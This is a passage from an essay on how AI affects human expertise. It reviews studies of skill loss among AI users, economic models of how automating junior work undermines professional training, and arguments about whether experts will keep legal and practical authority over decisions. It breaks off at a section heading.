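Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people kept thinking about the problem. Some asked only conceptual questions, some asked for explanations along with the code, and some had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood. Average quiz scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three patterns, people left the writing or the debugging mostly to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%.

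This seemingly good practical advice is based on only about 26 engineers who had AI, so each pattern describes four or five of them on average. The engineers also chose how to work with it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The comparison between engineers with and without AI is much better evidence than the comparisons among those who had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve or skip.

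| | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But such people in the AI group could pass by copying the answers, so that group probably ended up with weaker members. In the second version, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance. In the reading experiment, both gaps were clear. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that people solve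 fewer problems after using AI, but mixed on whether they give up more easily.

In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. As in the programming study, people chose how to use the AI.

A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to do fractions, so these participants more likely put in less effort, or missed the warm-up that the others got from doing the earlier problems themselves. They also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers. A lawyer or nurse would have far more at stake. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day or accumulates over years of use.

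Experience with calculators suggests that skill loss need not accumulate. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. They say generative AI might be different because a pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, whereas an AI system can do the whole problem. They regard this as a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

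### Accountants and pilots

Older automation has been in use long enough to show long-term effects. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had come to depend on software after using it for more than ten years, and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, and nobody had tested them before the software arrived. But the accountants had once done this work themselves, and forgetting is a much more plausible explanation after so many years than it is for the Polish doctors after three months.

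Airline pilots are the most thoroughly studied case, because they fly mostly on autopilot but must be able to take over at any moment. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but had more trouble keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. In another study, 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did.

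American regulators have responded mainly by asking for more practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. A government audit concluded in 2016 that the agency had no way to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. American rules do require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft in the past 90 days before they fly passengers in it.

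Gan and Gan compare these rules with stricter ones in nuclear power. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every year, operators also practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary, and take an operating test. Three landings mostly exercise the manual skills that pilots keep fairly well anyway, while the nuclear rules also cover diagnosis and decisions under pressure, which fade faster.

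### When a lost skill matters

People often lose skills without harm. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which regular users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. This hardly matters for most drivers, because their phones rarely fail, and when one does, the driver usually just arrives late.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes him as saying that 15 or 20 years later, "they don't need to open the belly". The newer techniques had improved enough to deal with many complications, though not all, without open surgery. This is one surgeon's memory, and during those years hospitals could presumably also call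 on older surgeons who still knew the traditional operation. If AI took over a skill so quickly that everyone stopped practising it at once, there would be no such experts to call on.

A lost skill is most dangerous when the tool can fail and people must take over immediately. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and software to check its work. In their example, an organisation with a mediocre automatic checker catches 86.8% of errors. When the checker first breaks down, staff still catch 75.0% because they have stayed in practice. With an excellent checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors but lets its staff stop practising, and they catch only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down.

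The second organisation may still be making the better choice. Even if its staff stayed at 21.5% throughout every breakdown, it would catch more errors overall unless the checker was down more than about 19% of the time. The choice is bad if errors during a breakdown are catastrophic, or if someone can time an attack to coincide with one. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how often real systems fail. But the reasoning is sound, and it implies that skill can disappear without anyone being careless.

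Promising to retrain people after a failure does not solve this, because training takes time. If training takes four periods to have an effect and a tenth of existing skill fades each period, an organisation needs to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs. A backup AI system could fill some of the gap, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

A breakdown is easy to notice, but when an AI system keeps running and gives a wrong answer, someone has to suspect the error before anyone can fix it. Checking for errors is therefore the skill most worth preserving in software, and the engineers with AI did worst at it in Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

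Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues note that machines can do fractions, but a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. The same may be true of reading routine scans or drafting simple contracts. Missing these basic skills is a larger problem for people still learning than for those who already know the work.

### Ways to keep the skill

The simplest change is to stop the AI from doing all the work. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 to practise maths in four 90-minute sessions. Students who used the ordinary version later scored 17% lower on exams without AI than students who had never had it. Another version gave hints but not answers. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), this removed the decline entirely, while Liu and colleagues say it only partly reduced the harm. On either account, the hints prevented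 at least some of the harm but did not help students learn more than they would have alone.

Bastani and colleagues decided which students got which version, so their result is stronger evidence for hints than the results from Liu's and Shen's studies, where participants chose how to use AI. The customer service agents who stayed faster during outages are a more hopeful example.

Another approach is to schedule work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" periods, in real work or in simulators, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without the system. The records are a good idea because without them a hospital would not notice a decline. The AI-off periods may not be enough on their own. The Polish doctors in effect had them, since they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, either for several days at a time or in alternation with AI-assisted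 ones, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was inattention, they may need feedback on what they miss more than they need extra hours without AI.

Tsim and colleagues consider skill loss the easiest of these harms to reverse, in principle, because a person who once had the skill can practise it again. People can also practise in simulations instead of doing routine work by hand. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less clear whether simulators can reproduce the variety of cases that a doctor meets in ordinary work.

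In a 2026 survey of American health workers that Lenharo reports, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established remedy yet.

Employers also have less reason to pay for practice as AI improves. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation that bears the full cost of its errors can keep its staff skilled enough to catch at least half of them during any breakdown. Maintaining that skill costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, because staff need to stay in practice anyway, but it adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker.

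## If AI does the junior work, how will new experts be trained?

In most professions, new recruits learn the work on the job while an employer pays them. The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million. Only part of this goes to the associate's salary. Some of the rest helps pay for the partner who corrects the associate's work and explains the mistakes.

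If AI reviews the contracts, clients will stop paying for the associate's hours, but the partner's time will cost as much as before.

### How juniors pay for training

The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why employers are reluctant to pay for training. A firm that teaches a skill useful only to itself will probably benefit, but if the skill is useful everywhere, a rival can wait until the training is over and then offer the trainee more money. Firms therefore have little reason to pay for general training, and few trainees have the money to pay for it themselves. Borrowing is difficult because a lender can't repossess a skill if the trainee defaults, and an employer can't rely on a promise of repayment from someone who is free to leave.

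In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo explains that the master usually trains the apprentice and in return pays less than the apprentice's work is worth. According to an older Kellogg Insight article on Rayo's research, interns at investment banks tidy up spreadsheets, medical residents draw blood and process paperwork, and new kitchen staff may chop vegetables for years.

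This deal gives the firm a reason to teach slowly, because an associate who has learned everything can leave. Garicano and Rayo have argued since 2017 that this is why apprenticeships often look longer and worse paid than they need to be. Some routine work teaches the junior, while the rest only compensates the firm for the training. When AI takes over work that taught nothing, the junior loses no practice, but the firm loses its reason to take on a junior.

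The first years of a career seem to matter for what people learn. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide of IESE Business School cites research showing that graduates who start work in a recession earn less for years. People who start at large firms earn more over their lifetimes, which one study attributes to better training. Ide also cites Matthew Beane, who found that in robotic surgery, senior surgeons could do more of the operation themselves and residents got less practice. A chief of surgery told Beane that most new surgeons "haven't had any experience doing it".

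### The floor and the ceiling

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain between juniors and firms. AI raises the floor, the least a junior must know to be useful, because it does simpler work at almost no cost. In law, drafting a standard confidentiality agreement is now probably below the floor, while noticing that an unusual deal needs a special clause is still above it. AI can also raise the ceiling, the most a fully trained person can produce, by helping experts get through more work.

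Their test divides the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. An earlier version by Garicano and Rayo divided by AI's own output instead, which is how Kellogg Insight describes the test.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior works for no pay beyond living costs, but can leave at any time and from then on earn the full value of what they produce. The firm decides how fast to teach. Let *G* be the yearly output of a fully trained person, *T* the years of training, and *r* the yearly rate at which both sides discount future income. A junior with *t* years left will stay only if full pay in *t* years is worth at least as much as leaving now. The firm must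 therefore hold back enough knowledge that the junior can produce no more than *G* × *e*^(−*rt*) at that point. Adding up the junior's output over the whole period, and discounting it, gives

value of training to the firm = *T* × *G* × *e*^(−*rT*)

Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the junior has to start with less knowledge and so produces less. The value is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, which is ten years if *r* is 10%. The junior then starts with an output of *G*/*e*, about 37% of an expert's. The firm therefore does best by quickly teaching the junior enough to produce that much, then spreading the rest of the teaching over ten years.

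If AI can outperform only people below that 37% (the ratio is above *e*), the firm's plan doesn't change, because it was never going to leave an associate below that level. If AI is better than that, associates must start with more knowledge, so the firm has less left to sell them, and training shortens to the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by *r*.

| | Expert's yearly output | Output of a junior who just beats AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
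|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 | 10 | $1.47 million |
| Better AI | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $1.39 million |
| Much better AI | $400,000 | $300,000 | 1.33 | 2.9 | $0.86 million |
| Still better AI, which also doubles experts' output | $800,000 | $400,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $2.77 million |

The firm has to cover the cost of teaching, mainly partners' time, out of this value. If teaching cost $1 million per associate, the firm would stop training in the third case. Garicano and Rayo warn that below the threshold, advances in AI can cause careers to collapse altogether.

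But the table also shows that the value of training doesn't collapse as soon as the ratio falls below *e*. With a ratio of 2, the firm loses only 6% if experts' output stays the same, and training is worth almost twice as much as before if their output doubles. Above *e* the firm is guaranteed not to lose, while below it the result depends on how far the ceiling has risen. Training is seriously threatened when the floor gets close to the ceiling.

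The simplified version overstates what juniors add to the firm, because it counts everything they produce as a gain even if AI could have done nearly as well for almost nothing. It also assumes that both sides know what an expert will be worth in ten years. An associate who gives up pay now for an expert's income later has to believe that AI won't have reached the expert's level by then, and it is hard to be confident of that in 2026.

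To apply the test, a firm would have to know how much its experts produce with AI and how much a barely useful junior produces. Law firms mostly record hours, and AI is making hours a less reliable guide to output.

### What each generation passes on

A law firm that stops training lawyers can still hire those whom other firms have trained. It keeps all the savings, while the whole profession has fewer experts to hire. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares this to overgrazing on common land. Unlike overgrazed land, which soon looks bare, a profession that stops training can appear healthy for years because its existing experts keep working.

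Ide modeled what happens when a whole economy does this. In the October 2025 version, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Experts can give routine tasks to novices or to machines. For each task they do, novices meet another expert, chosen at random. When novices become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own best idea, whichever is higher. The more routine tasks novices do, the more experts they learn from, and the more the next generation knows.

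Firms in this model automate more than is good for society. Novices would sometimes pay to do a task themselves to learn from it, but they have no money, and wages can't fall below zero. Novices also can't tell in advance which experts are worth learning from, so the best experts are not paid extra for teaching.

The model has three long-run outcomes, depending on the price of machines. When machines are expensive, novices do all the routine work and knowledge grows as fast as it can, which Ide calls full learning. At intermediate prices, novices share the routine work with machines and knowledge grows more slowly (constrained learning). When machines are very cheap, novices meet too few experts to replace the knowledge lost to retirement, so knowledge shrinks from one generation to the next (learning breakdown). The outcome also depends on how much experts know at the start. Below a certain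 level, they have so little to teach that novices demand higher wages, so firms turn to machines, and the next generation of experts has even less to teach.

In Ide's illustration, knowledge grows by about 10% per generation when a machine costs 1.2 units per task, grows by 2.5% when the machine costs 1.05, and falls by at least 13% when it costs 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they show that a steady fall in the price of machines can eventually turn slow growth into decline.

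The breakdown comes from automating junior work, but AI that augments it can have the opposite effect. If AI catches novices' mistakes, experts spend less time supervising them, so firms hire more novices and knowledge grows faster.

### How large the loss might be

Ide also estimates how much automating entry-level work could slow American economic growth:

loss = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)]

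The loss is in percentage points per year. *g* is growth before AI (2%), *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from learning from experts (65%). *θ* measures how widely experts differ in skill (0.5), and *T* is again 20 years.

If AI takes over 30% of entry-level tasks, growth falls from 2% to about 1.65% a year, a loss of about 0.35 percentage points. If it takes over only 5%, the loss is about 0.05 points. In the 30% case, 0.65 squared is 0.4225, and 30% of that is about 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.873, which becomes 0.9966 when raised to the power 0.025. That is 0.0034 below 1, and multiplying 0.0034 by 102 gives the loss of about 0.35 points.

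Ide combined the 30% case with a forecast that AI will give productivity a one-time boost of 7%. In that scenario, the loss of a third of a percentage point accumulates and cancels the boost by 2055, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With other values of *x* and *θ* that Ide considers plausible, the loss from automating 30% of tasks ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 points. The 65% is especially shaky because it isn't based on any measurement of what juniors learn from seniors. Ide took the midpoint (32.5%) of estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubled it, assuming that spread within a country matters just as much.

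The formula also leaves out AI's effect on new ideas. With Ide's values, a 22% rise in society's capacity to produce ideas would cancel the whole loss from automating 30% of entry-level tasks. A rise of that size is easy to imagine now that AI proves famous conjectures. Under the same values, a learning breakdown can't happen, because new ideas would keep the economy growing by about 0.6% a year even if AI took over every entry-level task. The breakdown, which is the most alarming outcome, therefore rests on different assumptions from the best-known estimate.

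Ide never called the estimate a forecast, and a June 2026 rewrite drops the three outcomes and the figures from its main text. In the new version, growth depends on which experts juniors learn from. If each expert takes on three juniors, the best third of experts can train the whole next generation. If machines reduce that to two juniors each, half the experts have to teach, including some weaker ones, so the average quality of teaching falls. Whether society gains or loses from automation then depends on how much weight it gives to future generations, and it loses if that weight is high enough.

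Both versions support the worry that firms will train too few people, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the cost.

### What AI assistants add and take away

The 2025 version also covers AI assistants that advise experts. An assistant lets experts who know less than it does work at its level, but it doesn't help those who know more. Assistants therefore help people who learned too little as juniors. Even if learning breaks down, output falls only to the assistant's level, not to that of an unskilled person.

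But juniors who expect to have an assistant later have less reason to accept low pay now in order to learn. Assistants therefore reduce the number of people who want training places, whereas automation reduces how many firms offer. In some of Ide's examples, an economy that would keep growing without assistants stagnates with them.

This conflict arises only if the assistant can't explain its reasoning, because a junior who works beside an assisted expert then learns only to ask the assistant. If the assistant could explain its reasoning, the expert would learn from it and pass the knowledge on. GPT-4o's success in writing out expert tutors' methods suggests that assistants may be able to provide such explanations. Ide points out that companies selling assistants have little commercial reason to offer them, since customers who learned the assistant's methods would stop paying for it.

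The worst case is an AI assistant that improves quickly and then stops improving. People give up learning while it improves, and by the time it stops, nobody is left who can do better. If it keeps improving faster than people could have, society loses its human experts but still ends up richer.

### Fewer junior jobs

The models assume that firms respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University tested this with American payroll records. In 2025 they reported that, since generative AI came into wide use, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Ide's 2026 rewrite reports a later estimate of 16% for the relative fall.

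A relative fall of 16% could occur if exposed occupations shrank by 10% while others grew by 7%, so it does not mean that 16% of the jobs have gone.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Ide's rewrite cites their estimate that junior employment fell 9%. The adopters mainly hired fewer people rather than dismissing juniors. Ide also cites an earlier study by Berger and colleagues, which found that weekly advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell 18% in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

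Some research, however, has found that AI helps young workers. Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suspect that that study's data were too coarse to show the losses. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI replaced low-paid office staff but helped young and inexperienced production workers. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the evidence on AI and jobs mixed.

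The main rival explanation is that junior hiring fell for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies hired too many people in 2021. The US Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made new projects expensive to finance. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this, in November 2022. A firm that needs to save money usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so young people would have suffered most even without AI.

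Garicano cites New York Fed data showing that unemployment has risen 30% among new graduates since the pandemic, compared with 18% among all workers. He also cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles in which hiring of new graduates fell 25%. He calls this the weakest kind of correlation and names over-hiring and the economic cycle as other possible causes besides AI. Simple before-and-after figures can't separate these causes.

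Interest rates are a much less likely explanation for the payroll study's result, because it compares workers within the same firm. A firm that cut all jobs equally when rates rose would not produce the pattern, which also remains when the economists leave out technology companies. But they can't fully rule out that interest rates affect some occupations more than others within a firm. A bank that postpones its new software, for example, needs fewer junior programmers but just as many cashiers. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison has a different weakness, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

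AI is therefore probably responsible for part of the fall, though nobody can yet say how much.

Employers may cut training because they expect AI to do the work, even before it can. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter presented hypothetical situations to recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations. Recruiters planned fewer training places when they expected automation, and cut more when it would affect a larger share of tasks or come sooner. These were plans rather than decisions, but they came from a country with a strong apprenticeship tradition, where employers might have been expected to hold on to trainees longer than most.

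A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. A hypothetical profession of 40,000 people with 40-year careers, in which 1,000 join each year and become experts after ten years, has 30,000 experts. If recruitment falls to 840 a year, the number of experts stays the same for a decade and is down by only about 5% after twenty years. A 16% fall in recruitment is therefore not yet a disaster for the supply of experts. A much larger fall would be, though the number of experts still wouldn't drop for the first decade.

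Because of this delay, today's results can't show whether AI works well without a supply of new experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that current productivity gains come mainly from people who developed their judgement before AI existed. Lovett describes a profession running out of expertise as a prediction based on current incentives, not something anyone has observed.

### What could replace the lost training

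The most optimistic reply is that much junior work taught very little. Ide accepts that automating such work doesn't harm learning, but has no systematic evidence on which tasks AI is taking over. The theory of apprenticeship supports the optimists. In the simplified law firm, training took ten years only because the firm profited most from that length, and the associate could have learned everything sooner. When better AI shortened training to seven years, the associate reached full pay three years earlier. Shorter training is good for juniors, as long as firms still find it worthwhile to train them.

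But even routine tasks that look pointless may teach something. An associate who has read several hundred ordinary contracts is more likely to notice an odd clause in the next one. Simulators could provide some of that experience. A firm could have associates review contracts from old cases, including some that ended in court, and compare their comments with what happened. This might teach them more than live work, where they rarely find out whether a clause mattered. AI could also act as a tutor, and in earlier experiments it harmed learning less when it gave hints rather than answers.

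But simulators and tutors replace only the practice that junior work provides, not the fees that fund it. No client pays for an associate to review an old contract as an exercise, so somebody else has to cover the associate's salary and the partner's time.

Medicine already uses subsidies to address this problem. American hospitals receive public money for training residents, mostly through Medicare, so residencies don't depend entirely on what residents' work is worth. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. A subsidy only has to cover the gap between what training costs and what it is worth to the firm. In the simplified law firm with much better AI, training an associate cost $1 million and was worth $0.86 million, so about $140,000 per associate would be enough to keep the training going.

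Ide suggests taxes or rules against automating entry-level work as an alternative, but a training subsidy seems better. A tax would also protect work that teaches juniors nothing, and firms could keep them busy with it.

Employers could also share the cost. If all the large firms in a city paid into a common training scheme, it would matter less which of them eventually hired a particular lawyer. Firms outside the scheme could still poach people, so such a scheme works best where a professional body can make everyone contribute. Lovett cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that many communities successfully manage shared land and fisheries with their own rules. Licensed professions such as law and medicine have bodies that could make such rules, but software development, one of the fields where AI does the largest amount of junior work, doesn't. Lovett thinks nursing and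 the building trades need the rules less because their trainees learn mostly through physical work that AI hasn't taken over.

Rayo also mentions that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify. This runs into Becker's original difficulty, since the firm needs a way to enforce the agreement, and a contract strict enough to do so would tie trainees to one employer. With loans, trainees would bear the risk that AI makes their new skill worthless before they have repaid the money.

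Rayo prefers to change education so that graduates start work able to do more than AI can alone. He would teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work and help people judge AI's output. Universities could probably do some of this, but they are better at teaching what can be written down than the tacit knowledge that associates pick up from partners. Relying on universities would also move the cost of training from firms to students and taxpayers.

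Firms will need new ways to tell who has learned something. Three academics at Queen's University in Canada argue in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that law firms, hospitals and universities promote people partly on early output, such as briefs written, patients treated or papers published. When AI produces much of that output, it is a weaker sign of the person's ability. A junior who takes time to learn may even fall behind one who lets AI do the work. The academics propose in-person exams, oral defences and reviews where people must explain their decisions. These would reward juniors for learning, but somebody would still have to teach them.

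All these remedies have to prepare people for work that will change while they train. Someone who starts an American law degree in 2027 and then needs ten years of practice will become an expert in about 2040, and nobody knows which legal skills will still be beyond AI by then. If experts are no longer needed to check AI's work, the money spent on training them will have been wasted. If they are still needed but firms have stopped training them, producing new ones will take more than a decade.

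## Will experts keep the authority to decide?

Experts now decide whether to operate on a patient or what a contract can safely leave out, and other people usually accept their decisions. Experts can lose this authority while they still have the skill behind it, and even ten years of training are then worth much less to them. They can also keep the authority after the skill is gone.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people will stay in charge. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They expect people and organisations to control AI, and controlling it to become a growing share of people's work.

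### The case for lasting control

The argument begins with how slowly organisations change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because nobody could let them learn by crashing. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so a system that works in one hospital may need a lot of adapting in the next.

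People also have to tell the machine what to do and check what it has done. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides software development into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was only about a third of the work, and Narayanan argues that AI isn't shrinking the rest. If so, a team whose AI writes all its code instantly still needs two-thirds of the time it needed before, so it can do at most 50% more work. Narayanan compares the expert of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

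Finally, the law holds particular people responsible. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons why doctors won't simply hand their decisions to a chatbot. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, including for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

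Even if all this is right, it protects older experts better than younger ones. If the change takes 20 years, a surgeon who is 55 today will probably have retired by then, but a resident who is 30 will be in mid-career.

### What the AI of late 2026 does to the argument

Good evidence still supports the claim that people must check AI's work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes consistency. A system that gets 70% of tasks right is very useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, because a firm can hand those over, but if any task might fail, someone has to check them all.

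In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and even checking the proof took few people. This appears to weaken Narayanan's claim, made that July, that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science.

Ten days before that proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI is pulling ahead on tasks with checkable answers while lagging on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The Riemann proof fits the claim about creativity badly, but it fits this distinction, since Lean can confirm a proof but not that the question was worth asking.

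Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, because people already forecast nearly as well as the randomness of events allows. Metaculus's team of bots has since matched its professionals, which is consistent with the prediction. If people really are near the limit, the bots should now stop improving, and the next few seasons will test that. Even a tie matters for experts' authority, because a company that can get equally good forecasts from software has little reason to leave the forecasting to ten professionals.

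The largest exception is AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their first essay, and they concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework only "unless and until" such a break occurs. He still doubts that a laboratory milestone could put everyone out of work at once, because a better model doesn't shorten clinical trials or rewrite regulations. That is a reasonable answer to people who expect sudden mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring for experts, because a much better model would give regulators a strong reason to rewrite the rules.

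*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may come gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore keep resembling earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. That may be nearly right for jobs, but not for authority, because a society can insist on a human judge even if a machine would judge better.

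Experts can also lose authority while keeping their jobs. Narayanan cites the steady number of translators as evidence that AI doesn't replace people, but a translator who now corrects machine drafts has much less say over how the text reads.

### How a profession holds on to its field

In *The System of Professions* (1988), a standard account of professional authority, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that a profession depends on its jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem. A profession claims this right in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and rival occupations compete for it in all three. The boundaries blur most easily in the workplace, where nurses on a busy ward pick up tasks that formally belong to doctors.

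Abbott also divides professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. The reasoning gives a profession much of its protection. If a diagnosis leads straight to a standard treatment, someone else can easily take over the work.

AI is entering the professions mainly through the workplace. A doctor may ask a chatbot for a second opinion, but the law still treats the diagnosis as the doctor's. Law and practice can differ in this way for a long time.

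The law supports professionals' authority to decide through licensing, which bars other people from practising, and liability, which makes the licensed person answer for mistakes. Professionals often complain about liability, but it also protects their role, because hospitals want someone to be accountable for each decision. Software can't lose a licence, but its maker can pay damages, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR has agreed to do.

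Suppose a clinic pays a doctor $30 to read a scan, and a software company offers to read it instead and pay for any harm. If the software makes one serious mistake in 5,000 scans, and each mistake costs $200,000 in damages, the company must set aside $40 a scan, so the doctor is cheaper. At one mistake in 10,000, it must set aside $20. If running the software then costs less than $10 a scan, the company can charge less than the doctor and still cover all the damages. Liability therefore keeps a decision with experts only until the machine is reliable enough to insure, so on this question its reliability matters more to experts than its scores on difficult tests.

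### Rules that require a professional

In medicine, American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. In Europe, Vara's software is now allowed to report clearly normal mammograms on its own. The software decides which mammograms are doubtful, and radiologists keep full authority over those. Regulators elsewhere may well start with easy cases too, because doctors add the least there and mistakes are least likely.

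American law is stricter on paper. Under rules against the unauthorised practice of law, only a licensed lawyer may apply legal knowledge to a particular person's situation, and in some places breaking these rules is a serious crime. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the case of Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help New Yorkers who were being sued for debt. The state provides a form with boxes to tick, but one box asks whether the person wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. A federal judge ruled that the Constitution's free speech protection covered the volunteers, but an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong test.

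More than 70% of people sued for debt lose automatically because they never respond. Many of them presumably have no lawyer, so the rule restricts their access to help without bringing lawyers any work.

Nobody is sure whether a chatbot that explained the form would break the rules. New York's bar association warns that chatbots "hover on the line". Some scholars argue that software is not a person and only provides information, as a printed guide does.

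Other states have loosened their rules. Utah lets businesses apply for exemptions from its restrictions on legal practice and on who may own a law firm, and Arizona has abolished its ownership restrictions. Lawyers and business groups petitioned the supreme courts of both states to limit the reforms. Arizona's court refused, and the number of approved businesses grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court tightened the entry requirements, although the state's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total, and the number of approved businesses fell from 39 to 11. Arizona's reform lets people who aren't lawyers own a law firm, and owners can decide how the firm's lawyers use software, but the reform doesn't let software practise law. Seven states have also created a new tier of legal providers, similar to nurse practitioners in medicine, and ten more are considering it.

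Kapoor and colleagues now criticise bans on AI legal advice as an obstacle to progress. This should make experts uneasy, because part of the case for their lasting authority is that rules change slowly, and two of the people who made that case want some of the rules to change.

### Clients who want the result

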